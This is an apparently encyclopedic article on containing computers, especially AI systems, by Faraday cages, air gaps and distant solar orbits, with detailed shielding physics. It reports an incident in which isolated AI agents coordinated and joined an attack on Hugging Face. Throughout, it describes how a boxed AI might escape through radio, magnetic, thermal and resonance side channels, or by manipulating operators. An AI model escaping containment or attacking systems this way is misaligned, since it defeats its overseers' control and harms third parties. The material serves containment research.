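# Faraday Cages and Solar Orbits as Physical Isolation for Computers

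## The idea of isolating a computer by metal or by distance

Physical containment uses walls, distance and missing connections to limit what a computer can affect or reach, without relying on its software. One form is a Faraday cage, an enclosure of conducting metal or mesh that weakens electromagnetic fields passing in or out. It can be as small as a box around one machine or as large as a building. Another form is to place the computer far away. Two candidate locations are L1 and L5, Lagrange points of the Sun and the Earth, where a small object can keep its position relative to both bodies. L1 is about 1.5 million km from Earth towards the Sun. L5 is on Earth's orbit, 60 degrees behind the planet and about 150 million km away.

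Isolating computers on the ground is common practice. Military networks, nuclear plant controls, stock exchanges and lottery machines often run behind an air gap, meaning they have no wired or wireless connection to other networks. Some operators add a Faraday cage so that eavesdroppers cannot pick up stray signals. These measures usually guard against outsiders who want to steal data or tamper with the system. AI safety researchers have borrowed them to contain a machine that might itself try to escape, which they call "boxing". *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a wiki page on the Alignment Forum, describes boxing as isolating a powerful AI from the world, apart from limited communication with a human liaison.

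Isolating computers has become a practical concern. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluator of AI systems, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another communicated in July 2026, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, which are software boundaries, so the incident is evidence about software isolation but did not test metal cages or distance.

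### What there is to isolate

In a 2014 summary of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the academic John Danaher divides an AI into a sensor that takes in information, a processor that transforms it and an actuator that acts on the world. Boxing the AI means limiting its sensors and actuators. This is harder than the scheme suggests because real computers also take in and give out energy in ways their designers did not intend, any of which can in principle carry a message.

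Network cables and radio are the obvious routes by which data can enter or leave a computer. Radio includes signals from the transmitters that manufacturers install, such as Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and cellular chips, and the faint waves that any wire gives off when its current changes. The current in the power line, which leads out of the room, rises and falls with the processor's work. Screens and indicator lamps give off light, and fans, disks and electrical components make noise. The energy the computer uses ends up as heat, which can also carry data. In 2015 researchers demonstrated BitWhisper, a technique by which two computers standing close together exchanged messages by warming up and cooling down, with no added hardware. Objects can carry data too, as when the Stuxnet worm reached an Iranian nuclear plant on a USB stick. So can people, who walk in with phones in their pockets, read the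 machine's output and act on it.

An air gap, a cage and a remote orbit each deal with a different part of this list.

| Channel | Air gap | Faraday cage | Remote orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network cables | Removes them | Does nothing about a cable that passes through the wall | Rules them out |
| Radio | Removes network links, leaves stray emissions | Weakens both | Weakens both by distance; a large antenna can make up for much of the loss |
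| Power lines | Leaves them | Needs a filter where the line enters | Rules them out; the machine makes its own power |
| Light | Leaves it | Blocks it if the walls are solid; mesh lets it through | Weakens it by distance; a laser still carries far |
| Sound | Leaves it | Muffles it at best | Rules it out, since a vacuum carries no sound |
| Heat | Leaves it | Leaves it, since the heat has to come out somewhere | Leaves faint infrared radiation |
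| Carried objects | Leaves them, and makes them the usual way to move data | Stops them only while the door is shut | Rules them out after launch, unless another spacecraft visits |
| People | Leaves them | Leaves them | Removes visitors, leaves whoever is at the other end of the radio link |

A cage weakens electromagnetic fields but does little about whatever goes through an opening. Putting the computer in orbit removes everything that needs contact, but radio and light cross empty space unobstructed. A shielded box in a distant orbit would therefore cover more of the list than either measure alone. It would still leave the authorised channel, a connection that people deliberately keep open to give the machine inputs, read its outputs or command it.

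### Frequency, wavelength and the decibel

Radio waves, visible light and infrared radiation are all electromagnetic waves. They differ in frequency, the number of oscillations per second, which is measured in hertz (Hz). Much Wi-Fi equipment works at 2.4 gigahertz, or 2.4 billion oscillations per second.

Wavelength is the distance a wave covers during one oscillation. It equals the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second, divided by the frequency. A radio station at 100 megahertz (100 million oscillations a second) has a wavelength of 3 metres. The wavelength determines how large a gap a metal wall can have before the waves start to come through.

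The decibel (dB) expresses a ratio between two powers. If a power P₁ goes into a wall and P₂ comes out, the loss in decibels is 10 × log₁₀(P₁/P₂), so every 10 dB divides the power by ten. A wall with 60 dB of loss divides it by ten six times, so only a millionth of the power from a 0.1-watt Wi-Fi transmitter gets through, or 0.1 microwatt. A good Wi-Fi receiver can work with about a picowatt, roughly a hundred thousand times less. The wall may therefore be no obstacle to a receiver pressed against it, though it is a serious one to a receiver in the next street.

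Losses in decibels add along a path, which makes the unit convenient for comparing metal with distance. In open space, received power falls with the square of the distance, so moving a receiver ten times as far away adds another 20 dB of loss.

### The cage and the bunker

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced the Faraday cage to the AI safety literature in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They suggested putting an "Oracle AI", a confined system that only answers questions, in a Faraday cage inside a concrete bunker. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes a cage containing either inert gas or a vacuum. The AI has no manipulators and as little control as possible over anything with moving parts, so that it cannot start to manufacture things. Inside the bunker, high explosives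 surround the cage, and a human gatekeeper controls the trigger. The paper gives no reason for the gas. A vacuum would silence the machine but would make fans useless for cooling it.

The paper favors "dumb" precautions over clever ones. An AI might hack an advanced electronic lock, but without limbs it could not kick down a wall. Most of the appeal of physical containment is that a wall works regardless of what happens inside the machine behind it, and an engineer can test the wall without understanding the machine.

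Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom call the effects of such measures well understood, and the companion paper agrees. This is fair for a closed metal box, whose behaviour physicists can calculate, but less obviously true of a working installation with doors, power and cooling. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also argues that people probably already know how to restrict an AI's capabilities, so further study would gain more by focusing on how to shape its motivation. That judgement may be one reason why so few people went on to work out the engineering. The paper adds that a well-designed box would leave "social engineering", the manipulation of people, as the only way out, and that a superintelligent AI would not be safe merely because it was inside.

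Bostrom's book gave a specific reason to use a Faraday cage. According to Danaher's IEET summary, the argument is that an AI could generate radio waves by shuffling electrons around inside its processors and use them to manipulate other devices. Removing the Wi-Fi card would not prevent this, but a Faraday cage might.

Experiments soon supported part of this. In November 2014, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel published AirHopper, a method for software on an isolated computer to send data to a nearby mobile phone as FM radio signals. In 2015 they published GSMem, which uses one of a computer's internal data connections to transmit on cellular frequencies. Both methods need a nearby receiver that is already listening for the signal. They are good evidence that a computer without a radio can leak data, but much weaker evidence that it could take over a device that nobody had prepared.

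Bostrom thought the box might have weaknesses that its builders had not noticed, and might give them a false sense of security. Danaher illustrates this by asking how many readers had thought of radio waves before someone mentioned them. A physically contained AI is also less useful, which its sponsors may not tolerate. Bostrom also describes informational containment, which restricts what information flows in and out, in the extreme case to a teletype that answers only yes or no. Even using both would not isolate the AI perfectly, because any interaction with a human compromises the isolation. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), an article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, also lists physical and informational containment as the two varieties of boxing, both of which limit "sensors and actuators".

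### The sea bed, solar orbit and Pluto

Distance came up at about the same time as the cage, in *Isolated AI with no chat whatsoever*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI. The thread probably dates from 2012 or early 2013, since commenters still refer to "SI", the Singularity Institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. The opening post is about how a superintelligent AI could still do harm from a computer with no connections and no screen. The power cable might serve as an antenna, the hardware might make noises that approximate speech, and even the amount of electricity the computer used would leave a trace in the power company's database.

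Some replies are dismissive on technical grounds. One commenter notes that capacitors and filters on the power line would stop signals from the computer's main circuit board, and that a slow signal from the power supply would be lost among signals from every other computer in the area. Another expects isolation to fail instead because commercial hardware is full of features the buyer doesn't know about, such as an undocumented Bluetooth chip or a wireless mouse adapter that also supports Wi-Fi, and designing simpler hardware from scratch would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

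A third participant asks why the whole system can't go in a lead-lined vault or a Faraday cage. The objection is that power lines still pass through the walls, people still carry electronics in and out, and any outside terminal needs a line to the computer. The reply is that the generator could go inside, with an airlock at the entrance, a ban on portable devices, and no outside terminals. The AI researcher Michael Cohen and colleagues later proposed a sealed room that holds the operator along with the machine. By this stage, one side is discussing what is physically possible, while the other is discussing what anybody would pay for and maintain for years.

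Solar orbit comes up in a similar exchange. One commenter suggests putting a computer with no output in a lead box at the bottom of the ocean. The commenter concedes that this would presumably hold an AI, but says one "might as well skip the step of actually making the AI". Others defend the example as an upper bound, because if an AI could escape from that box, no weaker one would be worth discussing. A participant then remarks that an AI capable of rapid self-improvement would be much easier to make than one able to break out of a considerably stronger lead box in solar orbit. Lead conducts electricity, so such a box would act as a Faraday cage, although copper and steel are the usual materials and lead is better known for stopping X-rays. The box in solar orbit is a figure of speech for extreme security, and nobody in the thread asks which orbit it would be in, what would power the machine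 or who would talk to it.

One objection from the LessWrong thread is a bigger problem for a remote orbit than for a cage. The objection is that programs never work the first time, so programmers must test and correct an AI for months, interacting with it throughout. It may already be dangerous the day before they box it, when only a couple of small bugs remain. Developers can build a cage around the laboratory before they start work, but a computer bound for L5 spends its development on Earth unless its operators send up the dangerous software afterwards. They would then need a fast link to the machine they want to isolate.

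*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) also discusses remote places. It models AI containment on the safety systems of a nuclear power plant, with four levels of defence. Isolation is the third, after safe design and monitoring of the AI's internal processes, and before last-resort measures against an AI that has already escaped. Turchin ranks locations by how hard communication would be. The Moon has no accidental internet access. Mars is better because the delay prevents quick access to websites, and Pluto would allow almost no communication. The ranking is three sentences long and does not include solar orbits.

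Turchin does not expect much from boxing alone, which might offer "something like 10 per cent probability" of stopping a malevolent AI. He hopes that many measures combined would work better. If about thirty measures each fail nine times out of ten, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9 to the thirtieth power, or about 4 per cent. This holds only if the measures fail independently, and a cage and a distant orbit may not. If the AI wins over an operator who then passes on its messages, both fail at once. Turchin also thinks that a very well isolated AI would be useful for little beyond abstract mathematical problems.

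The most detailed proposal for containment in space is a weak source, a blog post written with the help of AI. In *Preventing Existential Threat from Artificial Superintelligence*, alby13 (2025) suggests housing a superintelligence on the Moon, powered by a small nuclear reactor. Satellites and drones would watch it, people would monitor its exchanges with Earth, and guards of some kind would keep it from using lunar soil or ice to build tools and transmitters. The post treats cooling as a serious problem, since surface temperatures range from 127 °C by day to −173 °C by night, and notes that the AI might exploit its link to Earth to influence the people who run it. But it gives no figures for the computer's size, its power needs or the amount of data the link may carry, so an engineer cannot check the design. The Moon would also give the AI raw materials that an empty orbit would not.

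Little has been written about containing an AI by distance: a passing remark on a forum, a few lines in Turchin and a blog post. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an engineering design for containing a computer at L1 or L5, so any argument for containing one there has to rely on known physics and experience with other spacecraft.

### Computers in space for other reasons

Many proposals would put AI hardware in space for reasons other than isolation. *Lagrange Points Are the Next Frontier of Superintelligence* (Zhang, 2026) describes Lagrange points as sites with steady sunlight and room to shed heat, with fast optical links connecting the nearer machines to Earth. In November 2025, the startup Starcloud put an advanced Nvidia chip into orbit on a satellite the size of a small fridge. According to *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space* (O'Callaghan,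 2026), its chief executive's reasons are abundant solar energy and saving the fresh water that cooling on the ground would use. A longer analysis, *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026), covers launch costs, heat, radiation, chip failure, and physical and cyber security, but has no section on containing the AI that would run there.

The largest of these plans is SpaceX's Starmind system. American regulators have approved it, and it calls for another million satellites in low Earth orbit, according to Gough (2026) in *The ESO is Deeply Concerned About Space Data Centers*. Low Earth orbit begins only a few hundred kilometres up, well within reach of ordinary radio links, and a data centre there must exchange data with the ground to be useful to its customers.

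## How a conducting enclosure blocks electromagnetic fields

Benjamin Franklin noted in 1755 that there is no electric field inside a continuous metal shell. In 1836 the English physicist Michael Faraday built the first well-known cage, a cube twelve feet (3.7 metres) on a side. It had a light wooden frame with copper wire running across it in various directions, and a covering of paper with bands of tin foil that kept every part in electrical contact. Faraday insulated the cube from its surroundings in the lecture room of the Royal Institution in London.

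Faraday was testing whether air could hold a positive or negative charge by itself, without an equal and opposite charge nearby, and was not trying to shield anything. A wire inside a long glass tube carried electricity from a large machine into the cube, but the air never acquired a charge of its own. Faraday then charged the outside of the cube instead. Inside, a delicate gold-leaf electrometer, whose leaves spread apart when charge is present, detected no charge. Faraday "went into the cube and lived in it", with lighted candles and more electrometers, and could find no effect while large sparks flew off the outer surface.

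### How charges cancel a field

Metal contains electrons that are free to move. When a positively charged ball comes near a metal box, it attracts electrons to the near side of the box, which becomes negative, and leaves the far side positive. The separated charges create their own field, which opposes the ball's field inside the metal. Electrons keep moving and strengthening this opposing field until the two fields cancel exactly within the metal, which takes a tiny fraction of a second in a good conductor.

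The field also vanishes in the empty space inside the box, even though there are no electrons there to move. University of Texas' *Ideal Conductors*, a page of lecture notes, proves this using the electric potential, or voltage. No current is flowing in the metal, so the whole inner wall has the same potential. One solution for the potential in the cavity is that it equals the wall's potential everywhere, and a theorem guarantees that there is no other. A field exists only where the potential changes from place to place, so the cavity has none. This holds for any wall thickness and any charges outside, provided that those charges are at rest, the metal completely surrounds the cavity, and the cavity contains no charge. According to UCF's *Chapter 6. Gauss's Law*, any extra charge on the box ends up on its outer surface, even if it is added at the inner wall. This fits what Faraday saw from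 inside the cube, where the electrometers showed nothing while sparks flew off the outer surface.

### Charges inside the box, and grounding

To contain a computer, a box has to hide what is inside it from the outside. A hollow conductor does not automatically do this for charges at rest, and *The Feynman Lectures on Physics* got this wrong. In 1975, an exam at the College of William and Mary asked whether a hollow conductor shields its surroundings from a charge in the hollow. William & Mary recounts that a student, Beulah Elizabeth Cox, lost points for an answer that seemed to agree with the *Lectures*, and wrote to Richard Feynman about it. Feynman replied, "Your instructor was right not to give you any points," as quoted in Kip Thorne's *Feynman Lectures on Physics Definitive and Extended Edition Preface*.

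A positive charge in the hollow draws an equal negative charge to the inner wall. If the box was initially neutral, this leaves an equal positive charge on its outer surface, which produces a field outside. Grounding the box (connecting it electrically to the earth) drains the outer charge and removes the outside field. Caltech's *Errata for The Feynman Lectures on Physics* (2007) accordingly adds the word "grounded" to Feynman's statement that the fields on the two sides of a closed shell are independent. An ungrounded box still shields its inside from charges outside. In a classroom demonstration from Harvard's *Electrostatic Shielding*, a small electrostatic compass hanging in a metal can does not respond to a charged object outside, whether or not the can is grounded.

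Grounding matters less for a sealed computer than Cox's exam might suggest. The field outside depends on the total charge in the box, which doesn't change when charges move around inside. An ungrounded box might therefore have a constant field around it, but the AI in Bostrom's argument, which moves electrons inside its processors, could not use that field to send a message without getting charge through the wall. A ground connection is mainly useful for safety and for handling stray currents on cables that enter the room.

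### Currents and skin depth

A computer's stray signals come from changing currents rather than charges at rest. These currents often change millions or billions of times a second, producing changing magnetic fields as well as electric ones. A changing magnetic field creates an electric field that runs in loops around it. In a metal wall, this electric field drives circulating currents, called eddy currents, whose own magnetic field opposes the change. When a radio wave arrives, the currents in the wall reflect most of it and cancel most of what would have passed through.

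Shielding works in both directions. If a transmitter and a receiver change places, the same fraction of the signal gets through, a rule called reciprocity. It holds for copper and other ordinary metals. An engineer can therefore transmit from outside a room, measure what arrives inside, and learn how well the room would contain a signal sent from inside, at the same frequency and between the same two positions.

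Such a measurement gives the shielding effectiveness, which is how much weaker the field is with the enclosure than without it, in decibels. Power is proportional to the square of the field strength, so a field ten times weaker has a hundredth of the power, a reduction of 20 dB.

Inside the metal the field gets weaker with depth, because the currents near the surface have already cancelled part of it before it reaches the layers below. The skin depth is the depth at which the field has fallen to about 37% of its surface strength:

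δ = √(2 / (ωμσ))

Here ω is 2π times the frequency, σ is the metal's electrical conductivity, and μ is its permeability, a measure of how strongly it concentrates magnetic fields. For copper, σ is about 58 million siemens per metre and μ is practically equal to μ₀, the permeability of empty space. The field weakens by 8.7 dB for each skin depth δ of metal it crosses, so a wall of thickness t absorbs 8.7 × t/δ decibels.

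At 1 MHz the skin depth of copper is about 66 micrometres. A 1 mm sheet is about 15 skin depths thick, which gives 132 dB of absorption and makes the field about four million times weaker. At 60 Hz, the frequency of American mains electricity, the skin depth is about 8.5 mm, so the same sheet is only an eighth of a skin depth thick and absorbs about 1 dB. Even kitchen foil, at around 16 micrometres, is about ten skin depths thick at Wi-Fi frequencies.

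### Reflection, and why it depends on the source

A shield weakens a wave by reflecting it at the metal's surfaces as well as absorbing it inside the metal. In the 1930s and 1940s Sergei Schelkunoff, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked out a way to treat a shield like a section of electrical transmission line. His method divides shielding effectiveness into absorption and reflection losses, which engineers can add in decibels. A correction for waves that bounce back and forth inside the wall matters only when absorption is below about 10 dB.

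Reflection depends on a mismatch in impedance, the ratio of a wave's electric field to its magnetic field, measured in ohms. A radio wave has an impedance of 377 ohms far from its source and about 0.0004 ohms in copper at 1 MHz. The reflection loss in decibels is roughly 20 × log₁₀(Z/4Zₘ), where Z is the impedance of the arriving wave and Zₘ that of the metal. For these values, it is about 108 dB. The table gives both parts for 1 mm of copper and a distant source.

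| Frequency | Skin depth | Absorption | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 Hz | 8.5 mm | 1 dB | 150 dB |
| 1 kHz | 2.1 mm | 4 dB | 138 dB |
| 1 MHz | 66 micrometres | 132 dB | 108 dB |
| 2.4 GHz | 1.3 micrometres | over 6,000 dB | 74 dB |

The largest numbers have no practical meaning. Nobody could measure a loss of 6,000 dB, and in a real room far more would leak through the gaps around the door than through the sheet. The top row is also misleading for a room, where the sheet is neither nearly transparent at 60 Hz, as the absorption alone would imply, nor nearly perfect, as adding the reflection would imply.

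The 377-ohm impedance applies only in the far field, which begins about a sixth of a wavelength from the source. That distance is 2 centimetres at 2.4 GHz but about 800 km at 60 Hz, so at 60 Hz any room is in the near field of the wiring around it and the computer inside it. In the near field, the impedance depends on the type of source. A wire at high voltage with little current produces mainly an electric field, whose impedance is very high, so metal reflects it extremely well. A loop carrying a large current produces mainly a magnetic field, whose impedance at 60 Hz, one metre away, is only about 0.0005 ohms, much closer to copper's. Reflection therefore falls to about 32 dB, and after correction for repeated reflections, the sheet's total shielding is about 23 dB.

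### A closed room at low frequency

A calculation for a complete shell gives a similar figure and shows more clearly where the shielding comes from. Suppose a thin copper sphere of radius a and wall thickness t sits in an alternating magnetic field that would be uniform without it, and let B be the field that remains inside.

1. As B alternates, it creates an electric field around the sphere's equator of strength ωaB/2.
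2. This drives a current in the wall equal to σt times that strength, for each metre of the wall's width.
3. Currents that circle a sphere in this way make a uniform magnetic field inside it. Its strength is two-thirds of μ₀ times the current per metre at the equator, which comes to ωμ₀σat/3 times B.
4. This induced field opposes the outside field, but a quarter of a cycle out of step with B. The imaginary number i keeps track of the delay.

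The outside field is therefore B × (1 + iωμ₀σat/3), and the magnitude of the expression in brackets is the factor by which the sphere weakens the field. With a radius of 2 metres and 1 mm of copper, the factor at 60 Hz is about 18, or 25 dB, compared with the 1 dB estimated from absorption alone. The shielding currents flow around the whole room, so they depend on its size as well as on the thickness of the wall. The amount of changing field passing through a loop grows in proportion to the loop's area, while the path around it grows only in proportion to its radius. A copper box with a radius of 10 cm, made from the same sheet, would weaken the field by less than 3 dB.

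For the same reason, a seam that interrupts the currents does more harm than the small area of missing metal would suggest.

The shielding weakens as the frequency falls. At 1 Hz the 2-metre room provides about 0.4 dB of shielding. It provides none against a static magnetic field, because a field that does not change induces no current, so a compass works normally inside a copper room.

This leaves a way for data to escape. Software can vary the magnetic field of a processor's supply current by making the processor alternately busy and idle. If it does so about once a second, copper walls hardly weaken the signal. But the field of a small current loop falls with the cube of the distance, so at ten times the distance it is a thousand times weaker. The receiver would have to be close to the wall, and data would get out very slowly.

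### Magnetic alloys

The usual shield against static and slowly changing magnetic fields is a nickel-iron alloy such as permalloy or mu-metal, with a permeability tens of thousands of times that of empty space. The alloy works without relying on induced currents, by drawing the magnetic field into the wall, which carries it around the enclosed space and out the other side.

For a thin sphere in a static field, the reduction factor is about 1 + 2μᵣt/3a, where μᵣ is the permeability relative to empty space. With μᵣ at 20,000, a wall thickness t of 1 mm and a radius a of 2 metres, the factor is nearly 8, or 18 dB. The same sheet around a box of 10 cm radius would provide about 43 dB. Because shielding here weakens as the radius grows, magnetic alloys suit small boxes, while copper does better around large rooms. For a room, designers often nest several shells, which works better than a single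 wall containing the same amount of metal.

Mu-metal is expensive, and a single layer around the 2-metre sphere would need about 440 kg of the alloy, most of it nickel. Manufacturers have to heat-treat the metal after shaping it, and bending or knocking it afterwards reduces its permeability. Mu-metal also saturates at roughly 0.75 tesla, beyond which it cannot concentrate any more of the field. The Earth's field is only about 50 microtesla, but a large thin shell gathers the field from a wide area into a narrow wall, where it would reach about 0.15 tesla. An outside field five times as strong as the Earth's would therefore saturate the sphere and remove much of its protection.

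Ordinary steel is a cheaper compromise. A steel with a tenth of copper's conductivity and 1,000 times its permeability has a tenth of copper's skin depth, or about 0.85 mm at 60 Hz. For a contained computer, keeping phones and other electronics several metres from the walls would probably be simpler than lining the room with nickel.

### Wire mesh

Mesh is lighter than sheet metal and lets in air and light. The question of how well it shields is surprisingly recent. In the *Lectures*, Feynman considers a flat row of parallel wires and finds that the unevenness they cause in the field decays as e^(−2πy/s), where y is the distance from the wires and s is their spacing. At a distance of one spacing, the unevenness has fallen by a factor of more than 500. This result covers only the unevenness, so it does not show that the space behind a fine mesh is practically free of outside fields.

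Chapman, Hewett and Trefethen (2015), in *Mathematics of the Faraday Cage*, found that the shielding from a wire cage is not exponential. They had expected it to be, because a closely related method of numerical integration converges exponentially. They were also surprised to find almost no mathematical analysis of the question. They studied a ring of n parallel wires in cross-section, all at the same voltage, with an electric charge outside the ring at twice its radius from the centre. Without the cage, the field at the centre would be 0.5 in their units. The table shows some of the values they computed with the cage in place, and the equivalent shielding in decibels.

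| Number of wires | Wire radius 1/100 of the cage's | Wire radius 1/1,000 of the cage's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 (10 dB) | 0.240 (6 dB) |
| 20 | 0.070 (17 dB) | 0.141 (11 dB) |
| 40 | 0.023 (27 dB) | 0.069 (17 dB) |
| 80 | 0.005 (41 dB) | 0.030 (25 dB) |

Doubling the number of wires cuts the field by a factor of two or three until the wires start to fill the gaps. Thickness matters too, though only logarithmically, and infinitely thin wires would not shield at all. For thin wires, a formula that Chapman and colleagues derived gives the fraction of the field that remains at the centre:

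1 / (1 + n / (2 ln(1/nr)))

In this formula r is the wire radius as a fraction of the cage's radius, and ln is the natural logarithm.

They also proved a theorem for outside fields in general. Suppose there are at least four wires, r is no more than 1/n, and the potential stays between −1 and 1 within a circle of radius R larger than the cage. Then the field at the centre cannot exceed 4|ln r|/(n ln R). This upper limit guarantees that a cage works at least this well. The evidence that real cages do not work exponentially better comes from the computed values and the approximate formula, which agree closely when the wires are thin.

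A wire cage shields less well than a solid shell because like charges repel, so pushing charge onto a thin wire takes energy. Less charge moves onto the wires than onto a shell, and it cancels only part of the outside field. Chapman and colleagues calculated that if 40 points around the ring carried the charges a solid shell would have there, the field at the centre would be about two trillionths, compared with 0.023 behind 40 of the thicker wires. A real cage of separate wires does not acquire those charges by itself.

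They conclude that Feynman's analysis is incorrect because it gives the wires equal charges instead of equal voltages and treats them as infinitely thin. *Is Feynman's Analysis of Electrostatic Screening Correct?* (Subbarao and Mahajan, 2016) defends it. Feynman analyzed an infinite flat row of wires, and exponential decay is right for that case. Giving the wires a realistic thickness changes the size of the unevenness in the field but not how quickly it fades with distance. Feynman never mentions cages in that passage, and Subbarao and Mahajan agree that a ring of wires does not shield exponentially. They do see a conflict over thickness, because an approximate analysis by another mathematician, Paul Martin, predicts some shielding even from infinitely thin wires.

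A later article by Jakoby, Beigelbeck and Voglhuber-Brunnmaier explains how both sides can be right about the decay. It separates the charge on the wires into patterns that each repeat a different number of times around the ring. Close to the mesh, the field is mostly a ripple that follows the individual wires. In a large cage with closely spaced wires, this ripple fades exponentially, as Feynman found. The remaining field is smooth and reaches all the way to the centre. Feynman's calculation leaves out this smooth field because it gives the wires the charge they would need to cancel it. The textbook result therefore describes the ripple correctly but is a poor guide to how much field gets into a cage.

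By the formula, shielding a round room of 2 metres radius by 60 dB would take about 5,000 wires, one every 2.5 mm, if each wire's radius is about an eightieth of the distance between wires. Another 20 dB would take ten times as many. Adding a second set of wires at right angles improves the shielding by slightly less than a factor of two, according to Chapman and colleagues. Sheet metal is usually an easier way to get strong shielding. Even a metal shell with one narrow slit shields better than a ring of wires with gaps of the same width, because the field that leaks through a single slit is proportional to the square of the slit's width.

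### Mesh and radio waves

These results are for electric charges at rest. They remain a good guide for waves much longer than the spacing of the wires, with two important exceptions. Waves much shorter than the spacing pass through. The door of a microwave oven blocks microwaves but lets light through because its holes are far smaller than the oven's 12-centimetre waves and far larger than the wavelength of light. A mobile phone shut inside the oven still rings when called, a test that Chapman and colleagues credit to a colleague. The door has to stop enough power to protect the cook, but a phone can pick up a signal many millions of times weaker.

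Shielding also depends on the wave's polarisation, the direction in which its electric field points. *Homogenized boundary conditions and resonance effects in Faraday cages* (Hewett and Hewitt, 2016) extended the analysis to waves and to thicker wires. When the electric field is parallel to the wires, it can drive currents along them, and reasonably thick wires block it well. A cage has almost no effect on a field at right angles to its wires unless the gaps are extremely narrow. A cage of parallel bars would let through half of all possible polarisations almost unchanged, which is a good reason to use a grid with connected wires in both directions.

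The other exception is resonance. A metal enclosure has certain frequencies at which waves bouncing between its walls reinforce one another. A wave close to one of these frequencies can leak in through the mesh and build up until the field inside is stronger than it would be without the cage. Hewett and Hewitt computed this for a ring of 30 wires, each with a radius one-tenth of the spacing, and found sharp peaks close to the resonant frequencies of a solid shell. For a long cylindrical cage with a radius of 2 metres, the lowest resonant frequency would be about 57 MHz. The wavelength at that frequency is more than 5 metres, so the problem would still occur with a very fine mesh.

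The peaks become narrower as the mesh becomes finer, and in a real room the equipment and any people would lower them by absorbing some of the energy. But a test at a few fixed frequencies could easily miss them. An outside transmitter is unlikely to hit one by accident, whereas software that could vary the frequency of its own stray emissions might sweep across a range. A test of a mesh room meant for containment would have to sweep frequencies too, with the computer and its racks already in place, because they shift the resonances.

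## Doors, vents and cables: where shielded rooms leak

The walls of a shielded room are usually much thicker than the shielding requires. NAVFAC's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Shielding* (2026) is a model specification from the US Navy's construction command for rooms that must withstand the radio pulse from a nuclear explosion high above them. Its default wall is welded steel sheet 3.4 mm thick, and it says designers may need thicker steel for strength or to keep welders from burning through. In theory, 3.4 mm of steel absorbs well over 1,000 dB at 1 MHz. The finished room has to reach only 100 dB, but even that is difficult because people, air, electricity and data have to get in and out.

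A penetration is any place where a cable, pipe, duct or door passes through the shield. In rooms with welded, soldered or glued joints, doors and other penetrations determine the performance, according to Electronic Design's *How to Sustain the Silence of the Shielded Rooms*. Much more usually leaks through seams and along wires than through holes, as long as the holes are reasonably small, according to Clemson University's *Printed Circuit Board Design and Layout Questions*.

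### The slot rule

A slot in a metal wall forces the shielding currents to detour around its ends. The length of the detour depends on the slot's length and hardly at all on its width, so a hairline crack can leak as badly as an open gap of the same length. *Shielding to Prevent Radiation* (In Compliance Magazine) cites Babinet's principle from antenna theory, which relates the field behind a slot to the field around a metal strip of the same shape. It follows that a slot can radiate as effectively as an antenna of the same size.

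An antenna works well when it is about half a wavelength long, and so does a slot. For shorter slots, engineers use a rule of thumb, given for example in Passive Components' *Electromagnetic Emissions Leakage in Enclosures*:

shielding in decibels = 20 × log₁₀(λ / 2L)

Here λ is the wavelength and L the slot's longest dimension. At 1 GHz the wavelength is 30 cm, so a gap 1 cm long limits the shielding to 20 × log₁₀(30/2), or about 24 dB, even if the wall around it could provide 200 dB. At 15 cm the slot is half a wavelength long and the shielding is zero.

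| Length of gap | 10 MHz | 100 MHz | 1 GHz | 2.4 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 84 dB | 64 dB | 44 dB | 36 dB |
| 1 cm | 64 dB | 44 dB | 24 dB | 16 dB |
| 15 cm | 40 dB | 20 dB | 0 dB | 0 dB |
| 2.1 m (the edge of a door) | 17 dB | 0 dB | 0 dB | 0 dB |

If paint or dirt keeps one long edge of a door from touching its frame (bottom row), signals in the FM radio band, which the AirHopper technique used, come through as if there were no door. Even with a 1 cm gap, which leaves 16 dB of shielding, a 0.1-watt Wi-Fi transmitter would deliver about 25 picowatts to a simple antenna 100 metres away in the open, and a good receiver needs about one picowatt.

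The rule is crude because it treats the wall as thin and the slot as isolated. According to Passive Components, calculating a whole enclosure in any meaningful way is almost impossible because too many things affect the result. The rule does agree with working practice, though. A design chart in Design007 Magazine (2021) limits slots to half an inch (1.3 cm) for products that need 20 dB of shielding, which is what the rule gives at around 1 GHz.

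Where a wall needs openings, many small holes are better than one long slot, because currents can flow between them. A common correction for n holes close together subtracts 10 × log₁₀(n) dB from the shielding of one hole. At 1 GHz, a 10 cm slot gives about 4 dB of shielding, and ten 1 cm holes give about 14 dB. By the rule, 100 dB would require gaps no longer than 1.5 micrometres. Real rooms reach 100 dB because their openings are deep as well as small.

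### Tubes that radio cannot pass

A metal tube can carry a radio wave only if the wave fits across it. The metal forces the electric field along its surface to zero, so the field has to rise and fall again between one side and the other, which takes roughly half a wavelength. The frequency at which a wave just fits is the tube's cutoff frequency. For a round tube of inner diameter d it is

f_c = 1.841 c / (πd)

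where c is the speed of light and 1.841 comes from the shape of the simplest wave that fits a circle. A tube 1 cm across has a cutoff of about 17.6 GHz.

Below cutoff the field still enters the tube, but it dies away exponentially instead of travelling. Far below cutoff it falls to about a fortieth of its strength over each diameter of length, a loss of 32 dB. Closer to cutoff the loss is smaller:

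loss = 32 dB × √(1 − (f/f_c)²) for each diameter of length

Engineers call such a tube a waveguide below cutoff. It is the standard way to get air, fluid or optical fibre through a shield, because it blocks radio even when open at both ends.

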